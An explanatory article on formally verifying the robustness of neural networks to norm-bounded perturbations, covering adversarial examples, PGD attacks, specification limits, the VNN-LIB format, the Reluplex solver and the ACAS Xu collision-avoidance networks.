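# Formal verification of neural network robustness to norm-bounded perturbations

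## What does it mean to prove a neural network robust?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers use it on hardware, security protocols and distributed software, and for about fifteen years researchers have also applied it to neural networks. The requirement they have studied most is robustness, which means that a network that answers correctly on some input should keep its answer when the input changes a little. A robustness verifier takes a trained network, one input and a limit on the size of the change. It either proves that no change within the limit alters the answer, finds one that does, or stops without a result.

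### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the defect that led to interest in such proofs. They worked with image classifiers, networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change to each that would make the network return a different label of their choosing. Finding the smallest change is hard, so they used an approximate optimisation method. It succeeded on every picture they tried, and the altered pictures, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

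Random noise does not have this effect. One of Szegedy and colleagues' classifiers of handwritten digits made no errors on its training images after they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Changes averaging 0.058, chosen by optimisation, reduced its accuracy to zero. They concluded that adversarial examples sit in small "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around a picture rarely hits. Such errors could have serious consequences. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green.

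Researchers usually look for adversarial examples with an attack, an algorithm that starts near the original input and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most increases the network's error. The best-known attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which moves the input back inside the permitted range after each step. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust around the original input, because anyone can run the network on the altered input and confirm the error. If the attack fails, robustness is still unproven, since almost every permitted input remains untested. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, there are 17 to the power 3,072 permitted pictures, a number with more than 3,700 digits.

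Attacks sometimes miss adversarial examples. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten eight on which 200 steps of PGD, restarted ten times from random points, never changed the network's answer. An exhaustive search of the same permitted range found a version that the network classified as a two. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how often this happens by running both PGD and an exact solver on a whole test set of digits. With pixel changes of up to 0.4, the network's error rate was 39.22% according to PGD, but the true rate was 48.98%, so PGD missed an adversarial example that existed for nearly one image in ten. With changes of up to 0.1, for a network of the same design, the rates were much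 closer, at 4.11% and 4.38%. PGD was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the permitted range.

A defence can also make attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless, which made attacks that relied on those gradients fail. New attacks that Athalye and colleagues designed to work around this problem defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. They point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Showing this requires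 an argument that covers every permitted perturbation.

### The network as a function, and the ball around an input

Such an argument treats the network as a mathematical function. Once training is over, the weights are fixed, and a classifier maps a list of numbers to a list of scores, one per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The function alternates between linear layers and nonlinear steps. A linear layer multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, giving Wz + b. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry separately. In most of the networks that researchers verify, this function is the ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU makes verification hard, because without it the layers would combine into a single linear map and finding the worst input would be a routine calculation.

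"A small change" also needs a definition, and norms supply one. A norm assigns a size to a vector, in this case to the difference between the changed input x and the original x0. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 works on the subject, describe the usual choices:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length.
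- The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

The change (0.3, −0.4) has an L1 norm of 0.7, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L∞ norm of 0.4. Meng and colleagues also list an L0 "norm", which counts the entries that changed. The traffic-light attack changes only one pixel, so it is small in L0 even if that pixel changes a lot.

The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the chosen limit. For a network with two inputs, the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball a disc and the L∞ ball a square. Verification work mostly uses the L∞ ball, which is also the easiest to write down. Each input value x_i can lie anywhere between x0_i − ε and x0_i + ε, independently of the others. For images, pixels must normally also stay within their legal range. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight brightness levels per colour value. A correct proof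 about such a ball does not show that the ball contains the changes that matter in practice.

### The property and its negation

Let c be the correct class for x0 and let j be any rival class. The margin of c over j is the score of c minus the score of j:

m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

The network is locally robust at x0 if

for all x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, and for every rival j: m_j(x) > 0.

A local robustness statement covers only one input and the region around it, so it must be proved separately for each input. For a ten-class classifier, each proof must show that nine margins stay positive throughout that region.

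The negation of the statement is the form that most software works with:

there is an x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, and a rival j, such that m_j(x) ≤ 0.

Such an x is a counterexample. A verifier can search for one, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each input file in this annual competition for neural network verifiers defines what a counterexample would be. In the terms used by logic solvers, "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) then means that the network is robust and "satisfiable" (SAT) means that it is not, though newcomers often read these the wrong way round.

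A third formulation is an optimisation problem, in which we minimise the margin over all rivals and over the whole ball. The network is robust exactly when that minimum is positive, so the problem reduces to finding the sign of one number (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). A verifier can therefore prove robustness without computing the minimum, by finding a positive number that provably lies below it. One can also ask how large ε may grow before robustness fails. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call that limit the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from x0 to the nearest point where the network's answer changes.

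### What a verifier's answers are worth

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function with three possible values: 1 ("holds") for a proof of robustness, −1 ("violated") for a counterexample and 0 ("unknown") for an inconclusive run. A "violated" answer is easier for an outsider to check because it comes with an input that can quickly be run through the network. A "holds" answer covers infinitely many inputs, so it cannot be confirmed this way. The competition rules therefore require the tool answering "violated" to produce a valid counterexample when two tools disagree, and reject its answer if it cannot. A correct "holds" or "violated" answer earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

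The heavy penalty discourages unsound answers. A verifier is sound if it never answers "holds" when the property is false. Soundness is essential because an unsound proof of robustness gives no more assurance than a failed attack. But soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A verifier should therefore also be judged on completeness, which means that, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds.

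Most of the trade-offs in the field come from the time that complete verification takes. Complete verifiers use the exact set of outputs that the network can produce on the ball, and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers use a larger, simpler set that is sure to contain all those outputs. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the network is proved robust on the ball. If it does contain one, the verifier must return "unknown", because the network may never produce that answer. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, although raising the limit lets it settle more cases.

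To describe a network as a whole, researchers repeat the question over a test set and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at a stated ε. An unknown result counts against the network. One of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues examined, with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and ε = 0.1 in the L∞ norm, shows how far apart the available measures can lie:

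| Measure | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Classified correctly without any change | 95.82% |
| Also withstood the PGD attack | 88.49% |
| No counterexample found by PGD or the exact solver | 85.64% |
| Proved robust (certified accuracy) | 69.19% |

The true share of robust images lies between the last two figures. The gap consists of images on which the solver reached its 20-minute limit. An earlier method had certified only 65.23% of images for the same network. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the verifier, and a low figure may be due to either. For some of the other networks in the study, there was no gap, so certified accuracy equaled the true share of robust images.

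A certified figure is also a stronger claim than an attack-based one. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) compares what would refute each. If a developer reports that 88% of test images withstood an attack, one more adversarial example does not contradict the figure, which already allows for failures. A certificate for a particular image rules out every adversarial example inside the ball, so a single counterexample there shows that the certificate was wrong.

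### Model checking and theorem proving

Both terms are older than neural network verification and fit it loosely. Model checking, in its original sense, is the automatic and exhaustive analysis of a system with finitely many states. For example, a program might check every state that a traffic light controller can reach, to confirm that two crossing directions never get a green light together. A neural network with real-valued inputs has no such finite list of states, but a ReLU network has a finite number of cases, because each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. With n ReLUs there are at most 2ⁿ combinations, and the network is linear within each. An exhaustive analysis of these combinations is possible in principle, and in this spirit Kwiatkowska and Zhang treat "model checking" as another name for automated verification in general.

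Theorem proving means deriving a statement from premises by fixed rules, in steps that a machine can check. Some robustness verifiers fit this description. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 9* (2024) presents a well-known solver for ReLU networks as a set of derivation rules. The solver starts from the constraints that define a counterexample and applies the rules until it derives either SAT or UNSAT. Soundness means that whatever the solver derives is true, and completeness means that a derivation always exists.

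People usually take "theorem prover" to mean an interactive system, though, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which a person sets out the argument and the software checks each step. Hardly anyone uses these systems to search for robustness proofs. All 13 tools in the 2026 competition ran unattended from scripts, taking a network file and a specification file as input. Researchers in this field mainly use interactive provers to check the output of automatic solvers or to prove that a solver's method is correct.

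### A worked network

A network small enough to verify by hand makes the definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the same first layer in their own running example. There are two classes. Class A always scores 2.5, and class B scores h1 + h2. The margin of A over B is therefore

m(x) = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

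At the input x0 = (0, 0), both hidden neurons output zero, the margin is 2.5, and the network classifies the input as A. How far can the input move in the L∞ norm before the classification can change?

On the ball of radius ε, both x1 and x2 lie between −ε and ε. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving zero. That leaves four cases:

| h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 equals | Upper limit on the ball |
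|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2ε |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2ε |
| active | active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2ε |

In every case h1 + h2 is at most 2ε. The input (ε, 0) reaches this limit, since both neurons then output ε, so the smallest margin on the ball is 2.5 − 2ε. This margin is positive when ε is below 1.25, so the network is robust at (0, 0) for all those values. At ε = 1.25 the two classes tie at the input (1.25, 0). At ε = 1.3 the input (1.3, 0) is a counterexample, with a score of 2.6 for class B against 2.5 for class A. The maximal safe radius is therefore 1.25. It happens to be the same in the L1 and L2 norms, because (1.25, 0) is a nearest point where the classes tie in all three norms.

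The same network shows how an attack can fail. At ε = 1.3, the counterexamples fill little more than a thin strip along the right-hand edge of the square, about 2% of its area. Fifty random inputs from the square would all miss them more than a third of the time. PGD fails for a different reason when it starts in the left-hand quarter of the square, where x1 is negative and |x1| > |x2|. Both neurons are inactive there, so the margin is constant at 2.5, the gradient is zero, and the attack never moves. PGD also never moves from (0, 0), because common software sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to zero.

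Verification methods can be measured against the exact radius. No sound verifier can prove this network robust at ε = 1.25 or above. Given enough time, a complete verifier will prove it robust at every smaller ε, but an incomplete one may fail to do so even at values well below 1.25.

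## What do norm-bounded specifications capture, and what do they leave out?

An ideal specification would require the right answer on every input that a person could label, however someone had altered it. Nobody can verify this directly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a specification refers to an oracle, a function that returns the true label of any input, and that anyone who could write down this function would not need the network. Researchers therefore use a norm ball around a given input instead. They assume that sufficiently small changes don't alter the true label, and they require the network to keep its answer throughout the ball.

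Norm bounds are convenient for solvers, especially in the L∞ norm. An L∞ ball is a box, so two linear inequalities per input value describe it, whereas an L2 ball needs a quadratic constraint involving all the inputs. The two norms also permit different changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest L2 ball that contains the L∞ ball of radius 2/255 has a radius of 0.435. That L2 ball also contains images in which one colour value has moved by 0.435, or 111 brightness levels, and nothing else has changed.

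The usual radii are visually small. The first three rows below are settings Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition, and the last two come from work on handwritten digits.

| L∞ radius | Largest change per value, in brightness levels | Typical use | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | TinyImageNet photographs | none |
| 2/255 | 2 | CIFAR-10 photographs | practically none |
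| 8/255 | 8 | CIFAR-10 photographs | faint grain in smooth areas |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | handwritten digits | grey noise, digit easy to read |
| 0.4 | 102 | handwritten digits | black can rise to 40% brightness and white can fall to 60% |

At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every picture contains the same uniform mid-grey image, so no classifier can be robust at two pictures with different labels.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

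Even when ε is below 0.5, the ball can contain pictures that people would label differently from the original. Tramèr and colleagues looked for pictures like this that don't change the network's answer. They call them invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network's answer stays the same when it should change. To make them automatically, they took a digit, searched the dataset for the nearest picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the pictures, and an example succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, 21% of the automatic examples and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At ε = 0.4, 37% and 88% did.

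They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On 100 automatically generated examples, it returned the original test label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, and the network kept the same answer across the ball as certified, but for many of these images the original label was no longer right.

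How much this reduces the value of a certificate depends on the radius. For digits at 0.4 the reduction is large, because the certificate guarantees some wrong classifications. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. A radius of 2/255 is far below both, but it is less clear that 8/255 is small enough to preserve the labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that a standard L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 produces some pictures that no longer match their original labels, although only three people took part in its human study.

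Training for robustness can have side effects even when the ball is small. Among the ε = 0.3 examples that people had given a new label, an undefended network agreed with that label on 33%, and a network trained to resist PGD attacks of that size agreed on none. Networks trained for radii below 0.1 also agreed less often than the undefended one, even though these examples lay well outside their training radius. A better distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks same-label inputs as closer than different-label inputs is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

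### Do overlapping classes cap certified accuracy?

Zhang and Sun (2024) raise a related objection about the test set as a whole in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They argue that requiring robustness increases the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when some pictures are ambiguous. For example, a blurred animal seen from behind could be a cat or a dog. A robust classifier has to give every point in the ball around a picture that picture's label. Where two classes lie close together, balls with different labels overlap, and no classifier can give the points in the overlap both labels.

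To calculate a ceiling on certified accuracy, they estimate how each class is distributed over the input space and spread each distribution over the perturbation ball. They then count as errors all inputs too close to the new class boundary, along with the remaining unavoidable errors. For CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the ceiling is 67.49%, and the best certified result they list, from 2023, was 62.84%. On a synthetic problem with two inputs, where they knew the distributions exactly, the ceiling was 85.72% and a trained network reached 84.24%.

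Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, had reached the opposite conclusion by measuring distances between real pictures. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm. Balls of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) around two pictures would overlap only if the pictures were within about 0.063 of each other. When classes are this far apart, a classifier can be perfectly robust by assigning each input to the class with the nearest member, because a picture moved by at most ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other.

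The same measurements show that the argument fails for larger ε. The closest digits with different labels in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are 0.737 apart, so at ε = 0.4 their balls overlap and no classifier can be robust at both.

The disagreement is about whether classes of real photographs touch. Yang and colleagues measured a finite sample and acknowledge that closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in it. Zhang and Sun reply that taking or compressing a picture loses information, and that human annotators disagreed on the label of more than a third of CIFAR-10 pictures. Carelessness may explain some of the annotators' disagreement, but hardly all of it.

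Training may not find a robust classifier even if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are families of problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy. Low certified accuracy could therefore result from too little data, even when the classes do not overlap.

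The figure of 67.49% is less certain than the principle behind it. Zhang and Sun estimated the CIFAR-10 distributions by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each known picture. With 3,072 values per picture, the result depends heavily on the width of the bumps. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) also reports a result above the ceiling, 68.2% at the same radius, for classifiers that take a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Each of these certificates has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, which is too little to explain the difference. However, the excess of 0.7 points could be due to chance on a test set of 10,000 pictures, so it does not refute the ceiling on its own.

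More recent evidence also leaves room for doubt about the ceiling on certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, where the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of images. If a quarter of those are robust, the network already exceeds the ceiling. The Bayes error limits how many certificates one can hope for, but it doesn't affect whether an individual certificate is true. A limit remains even if only most of the nearby inputs must keep the label. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that the unavoidable error is then still at least as large as the Bayes error for strict robustness on a much smaller ball.

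### From single inputs to all inputs

Local robustness covers only the balls around checked inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that no finite set of balls can practically cover a high-dimensional input space, and that robustness on some balls does not imply robustness on others.

If the test pictures are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive, certified accuracy estimates the share of future inputs at which the network will be both correct and robust. For a figure of 66% on 10,000 pictures, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. The estimate does not identify which inputs those are, and it fails if the inputs come from a different source. It also gives little assurance against an attacker, who can start from one of the other 34%. An operator could instead run the verifier on each new input.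 A successful check would show that the network's answer is stable around that input, but not that it is correct, and a single query can take many minutes.

Global robustness is a guarantee over the whole input space. The obvious definition requires that, for every input x, every x′ within ε of x gets the same class as x. No classifier that uses at least two classes can meet this requirement. The class must change somewhere on the straight line between two inputs from different classes, and inputs on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together. In the worked network, (1.24, 0) belongs to class A and (1.26, 0) to class B, although they are 0.02 apart.

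Any usable definition therefore needs an exception near the decision boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen exempt inputs on which the network is unsure by requiring the class to stay the same only where the margin over every rival is at least δ. They then search for the smallest δ for which this holds. In the worked network, moving the input by ε in the L∞ norm changes the margin by at most 2ε, so every input with a margin above 2ε keeps its class. At (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5, this gives the exact radius of 1.25.

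The search is much harder on image classifiers. With a three-hour limit, their program left an average gap of 1.9 between its lower and upper limits on δ, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an older verifier. The guarantee also covers pictures of pure noise, because nobody has a formal description of which pictures are meaningful, so a network may need a high δ because of inputs that will never occur.

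Another definition limits how far the output may change, regardless of class. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form: for any two inputs in a given region that differ by at most ε, a chosen output may differ by at most δ. This suits a controller such as adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic should lead to similar braking. It is less useful for a classifier, because a small change in scores can still flip the class.

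Both definitions compare two runs of the same network, which makes them relational properties. Bounding each run separately gives far too loose a bound on the difference between them. In the worked network, with both inputs between −2 and 2, the score of class B ranges from 0 to 4, so separate bounds would allow two runs to differ by 4. If the runs' inputs are within 0.1 of each other, the scores can actually differ by at most 0.2. Fukuda and colleagues therefore track the difference between the two copies at every neuron and split cases on its sign. Their verifier solved more of 817 test problems than earlier methods did, but it remains incomplete.

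### Changes that no small ball contains

Many harmless-looking changes to an image are large in pixel-based norms. Brightening a photograph by 10% of the pixel range raises every value by about 25 levels, three times the usual L∞ limit of 8. Shifting a picture by one pixel can turn black into white along a sharp edge. A sticker on a road sign alters few pixels, but by as much as the full range. A certificate for the L∞ ball does not cover any of these changes, nor does it cover fog or a camera model that was absent from the training data.

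This objection greatly weakens any unqualified claim that a network is "robust", but not verification as a method, because a verifier can work with other input sets if someone can describe them. A uniform change in brightness is easy to describe as one number added to every pixel. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen encode perturbations of this kind, including shifts and blacked-out squares, directly in the problem they give their solver. For one small digit classifier and a black 3-by-3 square at the centre of the image, they found the exact margin above which no "2" can turn into a "3".

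Camera motion is harder to write as a formula. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, approximates it with boxes. Its designers use a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to compute the pictures that a slightly moved camera would take, then record the lowest and highest value of every pixel. These limits define the box that a verifier checks. If the limits are right, a proof for the box covers every picture that the motion can produce.

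The box contains far more than the images produced by the camera's motion. Moving a camera along one axis traces a one-dimensional curve through the space of images, but the box around that curve has 5,376 dimensions, in which each pixel value varies independently. A counterexample may therefore be an image that no camera position could produce. The boxes grow quickly as the motions get wider, which helps explain why the benchmark uses motions smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera, such as a hundredth of a millimetre of travel or 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

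Researchers train generative models to produce changes that have no simple geometric description. One competition benchmark joins such a model to a digit classifier. The generator receives a digit and a short list of numbers that control how it slants the strokes, and it passes the altered picture to the classifier. The verifier treats the pair as one network and checks a small ball in the space of control numbers. Another benchmark does the same for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway by camera. Its four inputs, which replace thousands of pixels, are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Work on text faces a similar problem because there is no obvious norm for measuring the distance between sentences.

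A learned perturbation set brings the specification closer to the changes people care about, but it relies on an unproved assumption that the generator can reproduce those changes. The certificate covers only the images the generator can produce, so it does not apply to real slanted handwriting or real runways that look different.

### Properties beyond robustness, and a language to state them

The same verifiers can check requirements that have little to do with perturbations. A common one is monotonicity, which means that the output must not decrease when an input increases. Checking it, like checking global robustness, involves comparing two runs of the network. Ladner and colleagues include monotonicity for networks that estimate how many records a database query will return and networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings.

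Until recently, VNN-LIB, the field's standard format and the one used for the competition's specification files, could not directly express a comparison between two runs of a network. Version 1.0 allowed only one network, with one input and one output. For the worked network at (0, 0) and ε = 1.2, a file would limit both inputs to between −1.2 and 1.2, and the solver would check whether class A can score no more than class B. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the solver then cannot reuse results from one copy on the other, and that the merged file is not the one that will run in practice. Version 1.0 also lacked a formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants, and it had no way to specify whether numbers are exact or rounded.

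Version 2.0 allows several networks, several inputs and outputs for each, and conditions on values inside a network. Every variable has a number type. Every query has an exact mathematical meaning, which Roy and colleagues also formalised in the theorem prover Agda. The following query, shown without its opening version line, states global robustness for the worked network, with ε = 0.1 and an exemption for margins below 0.3.

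```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,2]))

(assert (<= (- X[0,0] U[0,0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- U[0,0] X[0,0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X[0,1] U[0,1]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- U[0,1] X[0,1]) 0.1))
(assert (>= (- Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) 0.3))
(assert (<= (- V[0,0] V[0,1]) 0.0))
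```

The two declarations introduce two runs of one network, and "equal-to" specifies that both use the same file. X and U are the inputs, and Y and V hold the scores of class A and class B. The first four conditions keep the inputs within 0.1 of each other. The fifth requires a margin of at least 0.3 for class A in the first run, and the last requires that class A not win in the second. No pair of inputs satisfies all six, because the margin can fall by at most 0.2, so the correct answer is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds. If the required margin were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the inputs (1.19, 0) and (1.28, 0) would be a counterexample.

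The query still describes the failure, so the user has to negate the requirement. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises version 1.0 for this because the user may get the negation wrong, and version 2.0 has kept the convention. Adoption has been quick. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 specification, and tools used version 1.0 when they could not read a construct.

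## How do exact solvers decide the question, and why can it take so long?

Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, a ReLU network is linear. The network's equations, the limits on the input and the condition for a counterexample then form a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with many thousands of variables. But the states aren't known in advance, so every exact solver has to account for all the possible combinations. Solvers differ mainly in how many combinations they can avoid checking individually.

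### Reluplex

In one of the earliest attempts, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) used general-purpose SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas containing arithmetic. Their networks had an S-shaped activation function, which they approximated with straight pieces. When the solver returned a counterexample that the real network did not reproduce, they made the approximation finer and tried again. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), this approach could handle at most 20 hidden neurons.

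General solvers treat each ReLU as a choice between two formulas and work through the combinations. Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex, a solver that instead handles ReLUs as part of the arithmetic. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value and keeps all the equations true at every step, but it temporarily lets some values lie outside their limits. It repeatedly picks such a value, moves it back to its limit, and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. If a value is outside its limits and no other variable has room to move, the program has no solution.

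Reluplex extends this tolerance to the ReLUs. It represents each one as a pair of variables, an input z and an output h, and at first ignores the requirement that h = max(0, z). It then works as follows:

1. Bring values that are outside their limits back inside, as simplex does.
2. Once all values are within limits, look for a broken pair, one in which h differs from max(0, z), and change one of the two to match the other. If this pushes another value outside its limits, return to step 1.
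3. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split the problem in two. One copy assumes that the ReLU is active and the other that it is inactive.
4. Answer SAT when all limits and all pairs hold, and UNSAT when every copy has ended in a contradiction.

The worked network at ε = 1.3 illustrates the repairs. Here z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and s = h1 + h2. Both inputs must lie between −1.3 and 1.3, h1 and h2 cannot be negative, and a counterexample needs s ≥ 2.5. All values start at zero.

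| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | s | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s is too small |
| Raise s, using h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | first pair broken |
| Raise z1, using x1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | x1 is too large |
| Lower x1, using x2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | second pair broken |
| Raise h2, using h1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | first pair broken |
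| Raise h1, using s | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | none |

Reluplex has now found the counterexample (1.3, 1.2), where the margin is −0.1, without splitting. This depended on the choice of repair. If the last step had lowered z1 to 2.4 instead of raising h1, z2 would have risen to 0.2 and broken the second pair again, and the same error of 0.1 would have kept moving between the two pairs. Splitting after five repairs ends such loops.

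To prove robustness, Reluplex also derives tighter limits from the equations as it runs. At ε = 1, both z1 and z2 are at most 2, so h1 and h2 are too. A counterexample needs h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5, so h1 must be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so h1 = x1 + x2, and by the same argument h2 = x1 − x2. Their sum is then 2·x1, which is at most 2, so no counterexample exists. Reluplex again proves this without a split. On this network the argument works for every ε below the exact radius of 1.25. Larger networks usually need splits as well, but each split tightens the limits on other neurons and can determine whether they are active.

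### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and developers were exploring replacing the table with 45 networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has five inputs, which describe the relative position, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

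Reluplex was first compared with existing solvers on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. It solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within a second each and timed out on the rest. Its logs showed that it failed whenever a query needed case splits.

They then checked ten properties that the system's designers would want:

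| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | all hold | 7.8 and 3.5 |
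| Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 |
| Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
| Consistent advice within a given region (three properties) | 1 each | all hold | 5.5 to 50.1 |

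The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The violation after "weak left" was a real error, in which the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. The developers planned to retrain the network.

A network with 300 ReLUs has about 10⁹⁰ combinations of ReLU states, but Reluplex made only about 37,000 splits per network for the first property. For each property it settled, the maximum depth of nested splits averaged 69 or less across the networks tested. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

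Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five inputs and five L∞ radii. At one input the network was robust at every radius, and proving this took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05, 4,344 at 0.075 and 14,560 (about four hours) at 0.1. A larger ball leaves more neurons unstable, so the solver has more cases to check.

The ACAS Xu networks are no longer a difficult test. In the 2026 competition, several tools solved all 186 instances. The rules described by Ladner and colleagues allow six hours for a whole benchmark, or less than two minutes per instance on average. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since most of the tools ran on graphics processors.

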